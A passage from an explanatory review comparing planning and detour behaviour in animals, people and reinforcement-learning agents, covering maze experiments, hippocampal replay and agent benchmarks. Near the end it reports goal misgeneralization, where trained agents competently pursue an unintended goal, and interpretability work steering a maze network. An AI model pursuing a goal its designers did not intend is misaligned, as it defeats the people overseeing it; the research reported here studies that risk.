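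Luck looks more likely given the later experiments. Gentry and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same maze and procedure, except that all 18 paths were full length. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5 per cent took one of the two paths nearest the blocked alley. Neither using a 40-watt bulb nor moving the light restored the preference for the shortcut. Tolman and colleagues had suggested that most of their rats missed the shortcut because they had too little training, so Gentry's group gave other rats nine extra runs. None of those rats took path 6 either. In 1958, Birch and Korn counted every path a rat entered as well as the one it finally chose. The four paths nearest the alley accounted for over half of all entries, and the three pointing towards the food accounted for no more than 18 per cent.

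Two further experiments in Kim's review suggest what the rats had learned instead. In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats for eleven days in a maze with eight choice points, until they made about one error in every three runs. When the experimenters blocked the route and offered ten new paths, 52.5 per cent of the rats took one of the two nearest the old one, which led away from the food, and five per cent took the one that pointed to it. In 1967 Young and colleagues used a closed maze that rats could not see out of. These rats favoured paths on the side where the food had been, but their training route had more right turns than left, and rats trained on a route with equal numbers of each showed no such preference.

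People do little better than rats at finding the shortcut. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built a virtual sunburst maze and tested three groups of 20. With a light above the goal in both training and test, four people took the path to the goal, more than took any other path. With even lighting, one person took it, while seven took one of the two paths nearest the blocked alley. A third group trained with the light at the goal, but the light was moved 90 degrees for the test. This group showed no systematic preference for either the old goal or the light. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies* describes three more experiments with a virtual copy of Tolman's maze. Participants tended to follow the learned route or head for the light, even when the experimenters added distant landmarks or gave them better information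 about their own movements.

In March 2026, a researcher who posts as elduvelle (2026) announced a meta-analysis of these studies, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*. According to the announcement, the most solid replications found completely different results from the original, and those with somewhat similar results had too few subjects or poor designs. The 36 per cent result in the original study is now weak evidence that rats take shortcuts across ground they have never crossed.

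Even a reliable shortcut in this maze would be weak evidence of lookahead search. The rat has never been to the end of any of the new paths, so it has no stored transitions to search through. It needs a sense of which way the food lies, and can then take whichever path points in that direction. For the same reason, the failures don't show that rats or people cannot search a maze whose connections they know. Stanton, Wilson and Foreman (2003), in *Human shortcut performance in a computer-simulated maze*, let people explore two parallel outer paths, one joining places A and B and the other joining C and D. The people later failed to find shortcuts between the four places, as hamsters had in an earlier experiment. Neither the people nor the hamsters had been shown how the two paths fitted together, so they could not have found the shortcuts by searching the connections they knew.

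### The Tartarus maze

A fairer test lets the subject learn a space thoroughly and then changes which parts of it connect. In the Tartarus maze, de Cothi and colleagues did this 25 times in a row with nine rats, 18 people and three kinds of simulated agent. The maze was a ten-by-ten grid of removable platforms. One platform held a hidden reward, chocolate milk for the rats and money for the people, and a black curtain or wall on one side helped them orient themselves. The rats walked on a real maze two metres across. The people wore virtual-reality headsets, and fog on the floor hid each missing platform until they were next to it.

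The rats and people first trained with all the platforms in place until they could reliably reach the goal from the far edges within 45 seconds. This took the rats about 24 sessions and the people about 41 minutes. The experimenters then removed platforms to leave gaps that no subject could cross. Each of the 25 layouts stayed in place for ten trials, each from a different start, and every subject had the same layouts and starts in the same order. Some layouts had dead ends or gaps around the goal, so the subject had to move away from the goal before reaching it.

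Rats and people both improved over the ten trials with a layout. People generally found the goal more often and by more direct routes, but the rats did better on three layouts. Rats and people tended to spend their time in the same parts of the maze, with a correlation of 0.67. On many layouts they reached the goal on the first trial, sometimes by a nearly optimal route.

Of the three simulated agents, one used stored values, one used a successor table, and one used model-based search. The model-based agent kept a map of which platforms were present and updated the map whenever it stood next to a change. Before each move, it used the A* search algorithm to find the shortest route.

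To compare the agents with a rat or person, de Cothi and colleagues made each agent follow the subject's path, square by square. At each square the agent calculated the value of each available move, and a formula converted these values into probabilities, with higher-valued moves more probable. The higher the probabilities an agent gave to the subject's moves, the higher its likelihood score. The researchers chose each agent's learning rate and discount factor to maximize this score for each individual, then compared the agents trial by trial.

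The successor agent scored highest on 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. It also scored highest overall for both species, followed by the model-based agent and then the agent with stored values. If the three had fitted equally well, each would have scored highest on about a third of the trials.

De Cothi and colleagues also ran the agents in the maze, with 100 simulated runs for each rat and person. Before each layout, an agent learned from everything its rat or person had done on the earlier layouts. The model-based agent reached the goal most often, and on the first five trials of a layout it did better than both rats and people. The successor agent was less successful but took routes more like those of the rats and people. The agent with stored values got worse over the ten trials as the starting points became harder.

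This is consistent with the result from the ring, even though a successor table there sends the agent straight back towards the block. The two tests measure different things. In the ring, the experimenter keeps the agent at the block and then scores a single choice from the start. In the Tartarus maze, the likelihood score covers every move of every trial, and the agent updates its table as it goes. Over ten trials it has time to correct its rows, just as walking the route again corrected the stored values in the ring.

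The successor agent in the Tartarus study also learned faster than the one in the ring, because it kept a fading record of the squares it had recently visited and gave each of them a share of every correction. With a discount of 0.9, the square just before the current one would get 45 per cent of the correction and the one before that about 20 per cent. But de Cothi and colleagues report that these agents at first made errors like those of the agent with stored values and avoided dead ends only after a few trials, so they still had the weakness that the strict test exposes.

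That weakness may partly explain why it fitted so well. Rats and people make mistakes after a change, and an agent gets a higher likelihood score for making similar mistakes than for making fewer. A model-based agent that always finds the shortest route on its map scores poorly when compared with a person who plans but gives up early, forgets a gap or takes the safe way round. De Cothi and colleagues note that rats may choose routes to avoid predators or to find somewhere to groom, which none of the three agents did.

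The result also depends on which agents the study compared. Earlier studies of people in virtual mazes had found a mixture of model-based and model-free choices, but according to de Cothi and colleagues they had not tested a successor agent. The Tartarus study left out replay because random replay would have made the likelihoods vary from run to run. It also had no agent that searched only a few moves ahead. A shallow search that falls back on stored values would make some of the same errors as a successor table, and might have matched behavior better on some of the trials where the successor agent fit best.

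For people, the evidence of search is more direct but mixed. De Cothi and colleagues measured how far each person's path lay from the paths the agents took when they moved freely. People's paths were closest to the model-based agent's on the first five trials of a layout and to the successor agent's on the last five. The researchers suggest that people plan when a layout is new and later switch to a method that takes less computation. But they chose starting points that made the routes longer and more winding on later trials, so people may have stopped planning because the routes got too long, not because they knew the layout. Also, by the likelihood score, the successor agent fitted people best on both early and late trials.

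The case against simple stored values is much stronger. Rats and people both found ways round new gaps where the agent with stored values failed, and that agent ranked last for both species in every comparison of fit or route. The experiment did not isolate the first decision after a subject discovered a gap, where a successor table and a search would disagree most.

### Changed rewards and changed connections

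An experimenter can distinguish a successor table from search by comparing two changes that call for the same new choice. A table learned step by step adapts immediately when the rewards move, but not when the connections between places change.

Some of the early experiments on reasoning in rats tested only the first kind of change. Dewsbury describes a 1932 experiment in which Norman Maier let rats explore three tables joined by raised walkways. Maier then fed a rat on one table and put it on another. The rat went to the food, and Maier concluded that rats can reason by combining two separate experiences. Wolfe and Spragg ran similar tests in 1934 and attributed the solutions to ordinary learning. A successor table would account for Maier's result without any search, as it would for latent learning in the ring.

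Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Participants learned two short chains of states. In one, state 1 led to 3 and then 5, and in the other, state 2 led to 4 and then 6. One chain ended in a larger reward, so participants learned to prefer its starting state. In a second stage, they learned about a change by starting from the middle states, without seeing 1 or 2, much like an agent kept beside the block. The experimenters then asked them about the two starting states again.

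Suppose state 5 gives a reward of 10 and state 6 gives a reward of 1. In one condition, the rewards swap, so state 5 gives 1 and state 6 gives 10. In the other, the rewards stay the same but the middle connections swap, so state 3 now leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. In both conditions, someone who starts in state 1 now gets a reward of 1 and someone who starts in state 2 gets 10, so the correct preference changes from state 1 to state 2 by the same amount.

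| Mechanism | After the rewards trade places | After the connections cross over |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values, no replay | Still prefers 1 | Still prefers 1 |
| Stored successor table, no replay | Switches to 2 | Still prefers 1 |
| Search over an updated model | Switches to 2 | Switches to 2 |

When the connections change, the successor table fails for the same reason as in the ring, which is that one of its rows is out of date. The row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5.

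People switched in both conditions, but more after a change in rewards than after a change in connections. People using only a successor table would not have switched when the connections were crossed, and people using only a full search that treated both changes alike would have switched equally often in both conditions. The pattern supports a mixture, in which people consult stored predictions and also do some computing with the new connections. De Cothi and colleagues cite this work alongside their own as evidence that people combine the two.

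Partly flexible behavior could arise without a search at the moment of choice. Replay before the test could correct part of the table, and a table with correlated entries could shift partway without replay. Averaging could also hide differences between people. If some searched and others relied entirely on their tables, the group would look partly flexible even though no individual was partly flexible.

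The experiment does show that people can use a new connection to revise a choice made two steps earlier, without travelling the route again. The Tartarus maze could not show this, because its subjects travelled each new layout for ten trials. But the chains are only two steps long and offer a single choice at the start. To get them right, a person has to follow one connection to the next, but has no reason to look further ahead or compare branches along the way.

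## Visible barriers, removed barriers and reversed routes in animals

Many detour tests on animals use a single barrier, with food visible behind it, instead of a maze. Kabadayi and colleagues count at least 96 species tested this way. The tests are quick to run, and the animal does not have to learn a layout first, but its attraction to the visible food complicates the results.

### Seeing the food and going round

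In the cylinder task, an experimenter puts food in the middle of a hollow opaque tube, and the animal learns to reach in through one of the open ends. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one of the same shape. The correct action is still the same, but many animals now reach straight for the food and hit the wall. The usual explanation is that they cannot hold back the direct reach, rather than that they cannot work out the route, because they already learned the route in training.

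Several other findings fit this explanation. Toads, chickens, dogs, monkeys and human infants all find a detour easier when the goal is farther behind the barrier, presumably because it tempts them less. Damage to the front of the brain also impairs detours around transparent barriers, though not always for the same reason. Kabadayi and colleagues describe experiments in which marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did badly with a transparent box until they had practised at length with an opaque one. Marmosets with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned to reach into the opaque box but had trouble applying the solution to the transparent one. The transparent box therefore tests both self-control and whether the animal recognises a familiar problem when it looks different.

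Success in the cylinder task is no better evidence of planning, since the animal can repeat what it did with the opaque tube. When MacLean and colleagues gave the task to 29 mammal and seven bird species, the great apes did best. Ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows later scored about as well as the apes, and parrots did poorly. These scores don't show that crows plan better than parrots.

An animal might also fail because it does not recognise a transparent wall as a barrier, since such walls are rare in nature. Earlier studies found that chickens did worse with vertical bars than with horizontal ones, while herring gulls showed the opposite pattern. One proposed reason was that birds more readily treat a barrier as an obstacle if it resembles those in their natural habitat. Dewulf and colleagues tested this idea in a preregistered study of about 60 birds from each of four species.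 Changing the markings to look more like natural obstacles did not improve the birds' detours, according to the editor's published assessment of the study (Lukas, 2025, *What is the role of sensory perception in cognitive task performance?*). This counts against poor recognition as the main cause of failure, at least for the markings they tried.

The study also shows that detours are hard to score. One measure was how long a bird persisted at the barrier. In about a third of the trials, the bird scored zero because it never entered the zone beside the barrier. Lukas asked whether those birds had gone straight round or stayed near the start. The measure would give the same score to a bird that solved the problem at once and one that never tried.

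Hiding the goal once the animal sets off removes some of the temptation to head straight for it and makes the test more relevant to planning. In one version, a chick sees its goal through a barrier, turns away and chooses among four compartments, two of which lead to the goal. Researchers gave a copy of this problem to 24 robots with no preprogrammed map and no stored position for the goal. Guessing would put about 12 in a correct compartment, but 22 chose correctly, much as the chicks had. The robots relied on feedback from their sensors as they moved. Their success shows that an animal could pass without remembering where the goal is, though it does not show that chicks pass this way.

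### A spider that chooses before it sets out

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders with very sharp eyesight that hunt other spiders, often by long, indirect routes. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether a spider picks its route in advance. They put each spider on top of a wooden cylinder 25 centimetres high, from which it could see two bent metal rods. Each rod led from the floor to a raised dish, and a dead spider hung above one of the dishes as a lure. The spider had to climb down, cross the floor and climb the pole at the start of one of the rods. Once it left the cylinder, it could not see the lure again until it was most of the way along the correct route.

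Only the first pole that the spider touched counted as its choice. Each spider was raised in the laboratory and tested once, so it had no chance to learn which route was right. Across 12 arrangements of rods and lure, most of the spiders that chose a pole chose the correct one. The preference was statistically clear in five of the six pairs of arrangements. In the sixth, too few spiders chose any pole when the lure was in one of the dishes. Some arrangements required the spider to walk away from the lure or past the start of the wrong route, so a spider that headed towards the lure and climbed the first pole it met would often have failed.

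Many spiders chose neither pole, and most of these wandered the floor before leaving. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *Portia* attempts a detour only when it can see the route clearly enough. The high success rate therefore applies to the spiders that were ready to choose, and is weaker evidence of how often *Portia* can solve such a problem.

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species of jumping spider with a stricter version. The spider viewed two walkways from a tower in shallow water, which these spiders avoid. The experimenters removed the lures as soon as it climbed down, so it could not correct its course by looking at them. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020), a review by some of the same researchers, gives the totals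 as 251 spiders on the correct walkway and 15 on the wrong one, or 94 per cent correct.

The spiders must have remembered something from the tower, but not necessarily a whole route. Before climbing down, *Portia* turns on the spot and fixes its main eyes on one object after another. It could start at the lure, follow the connected rod back to the floor with its eyes, and remember only where that pole stands. This scanning rule gives the right answer in all 12 of Tarsitano and Jackson's arrangements. It traces a path backwards from the goal, but it does not require the spider to compare the two routes or imagine itself walking either. Tarsitano and Jackson found no simple rule based on the direction or type of route, and recommended studying the scanning instead. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes an account of another experiment, which says that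 *Portia* "plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning the possible route".

The spiders' behaviour on the wrong route suggests that they remembered more than the position of a pole. In Tarsitano and Jackson's experiment, almost half of the spiders that chose the wrong route gave up at the top of the first pole. Spiders on the correct route were much less likely to give up there, although the lure was out of sight from both places. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how the spiders knew they were on the wrong route. The spiders may have remembered which way the route should turn next, or roughly where the lure was.

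*Portia* also takes account of whether a detour is necessary. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019), spiders that had seen prey more often took a direct causeway when there was one, and more often took the detour when there was not. Those that had seen only pieces of leaf never took the detour. A spider could do this by comparing the two paths, or by going straight whenever it can and tracing a longer path only when it can't. An experiment with two complete, indirect routes of different lengths would provide better evidence of comparison.

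### Running round an obstacle that has gone

Removing a barrier makes the old detour unnecessarily long. Over a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that chickens tended to ignore a newly opened shortcut after using a detour for about 75 to 80 trials. Dogs also tend to keep to a practised detour. Mice do something similar after one or two practice runs, so habit is a less natural explanation for their behaviour than for that of animals with much more practice.

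Philip Shamash and colleagues in Tiago Branco's laboratory in London put mice on a platform with an obstacle between them and a shelter, then played a threatening sound to make the mice run for the shelter. In the first of these experiments, described in *Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), the mice initially ran straight towards the shelter and used their senses to get round the obstacle when they reached it. After 20 minutes of exploring, they ran to the edge of the obstacle and then to the shelter. They could do this in the dark, so they must have remembered where the edge was. When the experimenters took the obstacle away, the mice still ran to where its edge had been.

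*Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (Shamash, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, measured how often escaping mice still ran towards the edge of an obstacle after it had been removed, and tested what they had to do to learn this. With the obstacle gone, 42 per cent of 26 escapes on one side of the platform headed for where the edge had been. For another group, the researchers set an invisible line in front of that edge during exploration. Whenever a mouse crossed the line on its way to the edge, a laser activated part of its motor cortex and made it stop and turn. These mice explored the obstacle and the rest of the platform as much as the others, but only 13 per cent of their 23 later escapes headed for where the edge had been.

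To check whether the laser had simply taught the mice to avoid the edge, the researchers let another group cross the line twice before interrupting its runs. This group headed for the missing edge in 65 per cent of its escapes. Mice also learned when the researchers interrupted the next part of the trip, from the edge to the shelter, so learning did not depend on reaching safety quickly after passing the edge.

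These results fit a memorised subgoal, an intermediate place that the animal heads for on the way to its goal, better than a fresh search. A mouse that searched an up-to-date map would run straight to the shelter once the obstacle was gone. A mouse that worked out useful places from a map built by looking around should have learned about the edge even without running to it. The mice had learned a place they could head for from somewhere new, not just a habit of repeating a movement. When the laser blocked only the runs that began in the threat zone, mice still went to where the edge had been in 63 per cent of 19 later escapes from that zone.

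Persistence alone does not rule out search, because a mouse might be searching an outdated map. Shamash and colleagues simulated this possibility and several others. A model-based agent that immediately corrected its map took the direct route in 94 per cent of runs after the obstacle disappeared. Another model-based agent kept taking the detour because it judged whether each passage was open from its last 15 observations of that passage. Agents that used stored values or a successor representation also kept taking the detour.

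A further experiment provided evidence against the idea that mice search an outdated map. Mice explored the platform with an obstacle but no shelter. When they later had to escape with the obstacle gone, they ran directly to the shelter instead of going round. In the matching simulation, the slowly updating model-based agent went to where the obstacle's edge had been in 93 per cent of runs, and the successor agent did so in every run. The agent that used stored values could not find the shelter at all, because it had received no reward during exploration.

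Shamash and colleagues reproduced the mice's behaviour by combining two systems in one agent. The agent used stored values to move between regions of the platform, and when it had no good stored action it switched to a system that could find a direct route at once. This second system could be a search, but they note that an instinct to run straight towards a recently visited shelter would work just as well. They built the combined agent after seeing where simpler ones failed, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a new result. The mice were also inconsistent, since more than half the escapes in the basic experiment did not aim for the missing edge.

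The mouse results also weaken an old test for planning. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who set detour problems for chimpanzees, dogs and chickens, argued that an animal that has worked out the solution moves smoothly and without hesitating, while one that succeeds by chance zigzags in front of the barrier. But a mouse that runs smoothly past the edge of an obstacle may be heading for a remembered place instead of following a planned detour, and this only becomes visible when the obstacle is removed. Cashin-Garbutt reports that mice looking for food, with no threat, also ran to subgoals that no longer served a purpose, so haste does not explain the mistake.

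### Finding the way back

Remembering the route out may not help an animal much on the way back. One reason involves *place cells*, neurons in a brain region called the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* explains that on a straight track or in a maze with radiating arms, these cells often fire strongly in one direction of travel. The brain may therefore represent the same corridor differently on the way out and on the way back. This doesn't prove that the animal has to learn the return trip separately, because another part of its memory might connect the two.

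One possible connection is *replay*, in which place cells fire in rapid sequence while the animal rests, as if it were travelling a route forwards or backwards. In simulations in *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations*, a network had to combine pieces of several known routes into a new one. Two of the links it needed, from place B to C and from C to D, appeared in its experience only in the opposite direction. Replaying parts of that experience backwards supplied them. A rat that did the same while resting could take the right way home on its first attempt without searching for a route when it set off.

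Mice can handle frequent changes of start and goal. Pereira and colleagues recorded 59,651 trips, containing 282,855 choices, in mazes of 36 towers joined by removable walkways. Two of the mazes were designed to test choices where the shortest path led away from the goal. In these cases, the mice took the shortest path more often than chance from their first day in each maze, even when the researchers counted only the first visit to each place on a trip. Their choices depended mainly on how the walkways connected and less on the direction of the goal.

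This is strong evidence that mice learn how places connect and can use this knowledge for trips they have not practised. It is weaker evidence that they can reverse a route, because each mouse had many opportunities during a session to cross the same walkways in both directions. After such two-way experience, even a successor table can be enough for it to get home. A stricter test would allow only outward trips before the first attempt to return.

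### Replay that bends round barriers

Behaviour shows the route an animal takes but not the routes it may have considered. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, looked for such routes in the hippocampus. Their rats searched for liquid chocolate in a square arena with nine small wells. Every second reward was at a "home" well that stayed the same for a whole session, and the others appeared at random wells. Before each session, the researchers moved the home well and rearranged six see-through barriers among 12 slots, which allow 924 arrangements. Some rats went through more than 90 sessions.

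The researchers recorded up to 295 place cells at once. They mapped where each cell fired as the rat moved, then used the firing of all the cells to estimate which place the hippocampus was representing at each moment. When the rat stood still, the estimated place sometimes swept across the arena in a fraction of a second, which they counted as a replay. To measure whether replays followed the barriers, they scored each session high if its replays ran alongside nearby barriers and low if they ran into them. They then compared the score for the actual arrangement with the scores the same replays would have received under the other 923 arrangements. The actual arrangement scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the others in 27 of 31 sessions.

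The place cells themselves changed much less. Between sessions, firing patterns were stable in 58 per cent of comparisons of individual cells and 87 per cent of comparisons of the whole group at particular locations. This resembles a model-based agent that keeps its list of squares and corrects only the passages between them. Some replays did cross a barrier, and Widloski and Foster reproduced this kind of error in a simulation by mixing old connections with new ones.

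Replays that began at a random well ended at the home well more often than at any other, and the rat was more likely to go to the home well after such a replay. On average, replays pointed more towards the rat's future path than its past one. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* reanalysed the same recordings and treats replays as imagined runs of the animal's policy, which the animal can use to decide what to do. On this account, replays would be close to lookahead search.

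Other work offers simpler explanations for parts of this evidence. In *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that after a rat stops, its replays avoid the path it has just taken. Such replays may therefore point towards the rat's next path without influencing its choice. Replays can also avoid barriers without a decision. In the simulations of *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, replays went round barriers because the model included information about where the barriers were.

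Replay may also build a map that the animal can use later on its way to the home well, as *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* proposes. This would be closer to background planning than to a search at the moment of choice. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* found that rats replayed a new detour after the detour session had ended, even when that part of the maze was closed. Such replay could strengthen a memory, but the rat cannot take the replayed route next.

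*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* provides the most direct challenge to the idea that rats rely on replay for each choice. Rats in a maze chose between a safe arm and one where they received a shock. Most replays occurred at the main reward site, where the rats waited between trials, and these favoured neither arm. Very few occurred just before the choice. In one rat, two replays ran up the shock arm before it chose the safe one, which may have helped it avoid the shock or may have been unrelated to the choice. Another rat twice replayed the shock arm and then the safe arm, as if comparing them, but on trials where it had no choice to make. With only four rats and so few replays near the choice, the experiment cannot rule out occasional deliberation, but it makes it unlikely that these rats needed a replay for every decision.

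Rats may also think ahead while they hesitate. Kabadayi and colleagues describe how rats at a choice point sometimes pause and look back and forth while their place cells represent possible outcomes. This happens mostly when the problem is new and disappears with practice, as one would expect if the rats were deliberating, but this timing is only correlational evidence.

Damaging the hippocampus provides crude causal evidence. Spiers and Gilbert describe an experiment by Winocur and colleagues in which rats learned an environment two weeks before an operation that damaged the hippocampus. When a barrier later blocked the way, healthy rats readily switched to the next-best route. The rats with hippocampal damage did not, and often repeated their errors for days, although they still moved purposefully towards the goal. The operation affected place cells, memory and replay together, so the experiment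 cannot show which of them the rats needed.

A more precise intervention would change the replay of one route just before a choice and leave the rest of the rat's memory intact. Experimenters could try this by interrupting sharp-wave ripples, the bursts of fast electrical activity that usually accompany replay. But *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* found replays without ripples in rats that had to find their way around changing barriers. A rat that still chose well after its ripples were interrupted might therefore be using replays that the experimenter had missed.

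## Changed mazes and moved goals for reinforcement-learning agents

Experimenters can set exactly how much a simulated agent replays, whereas they have little control over what a rat replays. Sutton put three versions of the Dyna agent in mazes that changed partway through, and let each version replay ten moves from its model after every real one. In the blocking experiment, the agents had 1,000 moves to learn a short path to the goal. Sutton then closed that path and opened a longer one. Two versions, which stored a value for each action, reliably found the longer path after about 800 moves. The third, which stored a policy and the values of squares separately, earned almost no reward in the 2,000 moves after the change.

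The delay of 800 moves is poor evidence of slow planning. The longer path opened only when the short one closed, so the agents' models then contained no route to the goal for planning to find. The agents had to discover the opening by trying moves that had failed before. The rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze had already walked all three paths, so they could choose an open one as soon as they knew where the block was.

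In the shortcut experiment, the agents spent 3,000 moves learning a long path, and Sutton then opened a shorter one while leaving the old one open. Only one version, Dyna-Q+, found the shortcut. It adds a bonus to its updates for actions it has not tried recently:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + ε√n + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here n is the number of time steps since the agent last actually took action a in state s, and ε sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a square on the learned path has a value of 0.656, and the agent once found a wall beside it. The agent's model predicts that pushing at the wall will leave the agent in the same square, so the push is worth 0.9 × 0.656, or 0.590, which is less than carrying on. If ε is 0.001 and bonuses elsewhere are negligible, the bonus makes up the difference after about 4,300 steps, and the agent pushes. Replay also passes the bonus back to earlier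 squares, so the agent may go out of its way to test an old wall.

Sutton and Barto's textbook, in a passage reprinted in the course handout *Worksheet 9* (2019), explains that the model of the ordinary Dyna-Q agent, which has no bonus, contained no shortcut, so the more the agent planned, the less likely it was to step towards the opening. Occasional random moves rarely helped, because the agent would have needed many of them in a row. However, before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less than it could have because of the bonus, and in a maze that never changes it would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, later derived such bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and tested them in mazes with moveable barriers.

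Larger agents have the same trouble. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that two deep reinforcement-learning methods took more than 25,000 steps to react to a new shortcut, because an agent that has stopped exploring gets no sign of a change while its old path still works. Like the mice that ran around a missing obstacle, an agent that ignores a shortcut may still be planning with an outdated model. To test planning rather than exploration, the experimenter has to show the agent the opening.

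### Animal tests in a virtual arena

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated three-dimensional arena where a ball-shaped agent looks for food among walls, ramps and transparent barriers. For a 2019 competition, its developers adapted 300 tests from research on animals. Entrants knew which objects might appear but had not seen the tests, so their agents could not have learned the answers in advance.

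*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the competing agents with 52 children aged six to ten on 40 of these tests, four from each of ten levels. On average, the children scored 0.61 of the maximum and the agents 0.34. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing between foods, but the children were much better at getting around obstacles. Across all agent-child pairings, the agent scored higher on the obstacle level in about three per cent, counting ties as half. Half of the tests in that level were detours and half were routes up ramps. The comparison slightly favoured the children, who had twice as long for each test and could learn from one test to the next.

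The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, failed a detour around a transparent barrier. They ran into it and kept pushing towards the food, much like the animals that failed the cylinder task. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the agents responded to patterns of pixels and did not represent the barrier as an object. However, Trrrrr did well in a different maze with transparent walls, which complicates this explanation.

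Two further tests came close to a route reversal. Both used a fork-shaped fence, a shape of obstacle that had not appeared in training. In the first test, the food lay inside the fork and the agent started outside, facing the point. In the second, the agent started inside and the food was at the point. Trrrrr passed the first and failed the second. It may have simply kept pressing towards the food. An agent that does this can slide along the outside of a wedge and get past it, but from the inside it will get stuck in the corner, because it has to turn away from the food to get out.

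The evidence that swapping the positions mattered is weaker for the 30 agents as a group. Voudouris and colleagues compared each fence test with an earlier detour. The difference was just short of statistical significance for one fence test (p = 0.054) and just significant for the other (p = 0.031). Those two results are almost the same, and the paper includes no direct comparison of the two fence tests.

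*The Animal-AI Environment* describes how researchers later trained two standard learning programs on the tests themselves. PPO adjusts its policy from rewards without a world model, while Dreamer-v3 learns a world model and trains its policy on experience simulated with that model. Each trained for 25 million steps, and the training included one of the three variants of every test. Against the competition entries, Dreamer would have placed 25th and PPO 61st out of 64. A hand-written program that heads for visible food would have placed 27th, and one that moves at random 60th. Dreamer beat chance on four of the ten levels, but not on the level with fixed obstacles.

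Having a world model therefore did not guarantee success at detours. The results also do not show that PPO cannot learn detours, because Trrrrr and ironbar were customised versions of PPO with different training. They do show that a total score can be misleading, since a program that follows a simple rule towards visible food finished only two places behind one that learned a world model.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tests to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models passed some of the easiest tests. On the obstacle level they did about as well as the top ten competition agents, but their success rates were very low and the children did better. Each model could write at most 30 short action scripts per test and received one picture after each script, so it could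 turn halfway round without seeing food that it passed on the way. These are old models, and some of their failures came from steering, so the results are weak evidence about how well current models plan.

In October 2026, *ForagerSim* (2026) compared people with PPO and Dreamer in eight larger virtual worlds, and people still had the highest average scores. In a world of fenced houses, people averaged 3,452 points, Dreamer 2,292 and PPO 366. The gap was small in a 15-by-15 maze, where people averaged 339 points and Dreamer 320. Such scores depend on exploration, memory and route choice together, so we cannot tell from a low score which of them failed.

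### A capable agent with the wrong destination

An agent can also fail because it is heading for the wrong place. A well-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agents still made their way through unfamiliar mazes to the upper right corner. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

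These agents' paths show that they could find their way, although a score that counts only whether they reach the cheese would make it look as if they could not. During training, going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward, so the rewards did not favour the goal the designers intended. A moved-goal test separates the two goals, but it does not show whether an agent can plan, because an agent that fails may still be able to plan and one that passes may be using a learned rule to reach the cheese.

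Competently reaching the corner doesn't prove planning either, because an agent could do it with a rule that favours moves up and to the right and handles dead ends in some simple way. To test for planning, an experimenter would infer the agent's goal from its paths, then block the way there. If the agent promptly takes the shortest open route to the corner, it passes the detour test. An experimenter who measured its distance from the cheese instead would count this as a failure.

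Trrrrr may be a similar case. Its developers had rewarded it in training for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps. In one Animal-AI test, the food dropped out of sight into a hole, and Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching for it. Voudouris and colleagues point out that ironbar also failed this test, so the ramp may not have been the only problem. But we cannot tell from a count of passes and failures whether an agent prefers the ramp or has forgotten the food.

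In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied one of the maze networks further. Its cheese had always been somewhere in a region near the upper right corner during training. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout, so its goal was not simply "the corner". The researchers identified eleven channels, or sets of activations, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly control where the agent went by changing these activations, which shows that the network used the cheese's location to choose its moves. This doesn't establish how the network found a route, since a rule that maps layouts to moves could also take the destination as an input.

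### A Sokoban network that uses extra time

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that seems to plan although no one programmed it to. One reason for the study is that a planner with the wrong goal could pursue it effectively in situations its designers never tested. The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 and that Bush and colleagues also studied. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single bad push can make a level impossible to solve.

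Each layer of the DRC's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of activations for every square. The network updates each set using information from that square and its neighbors. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for nine rounds of computation. The last layer's output feeds back into the first, and a summary of the whole board helps information travel between distant squares. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

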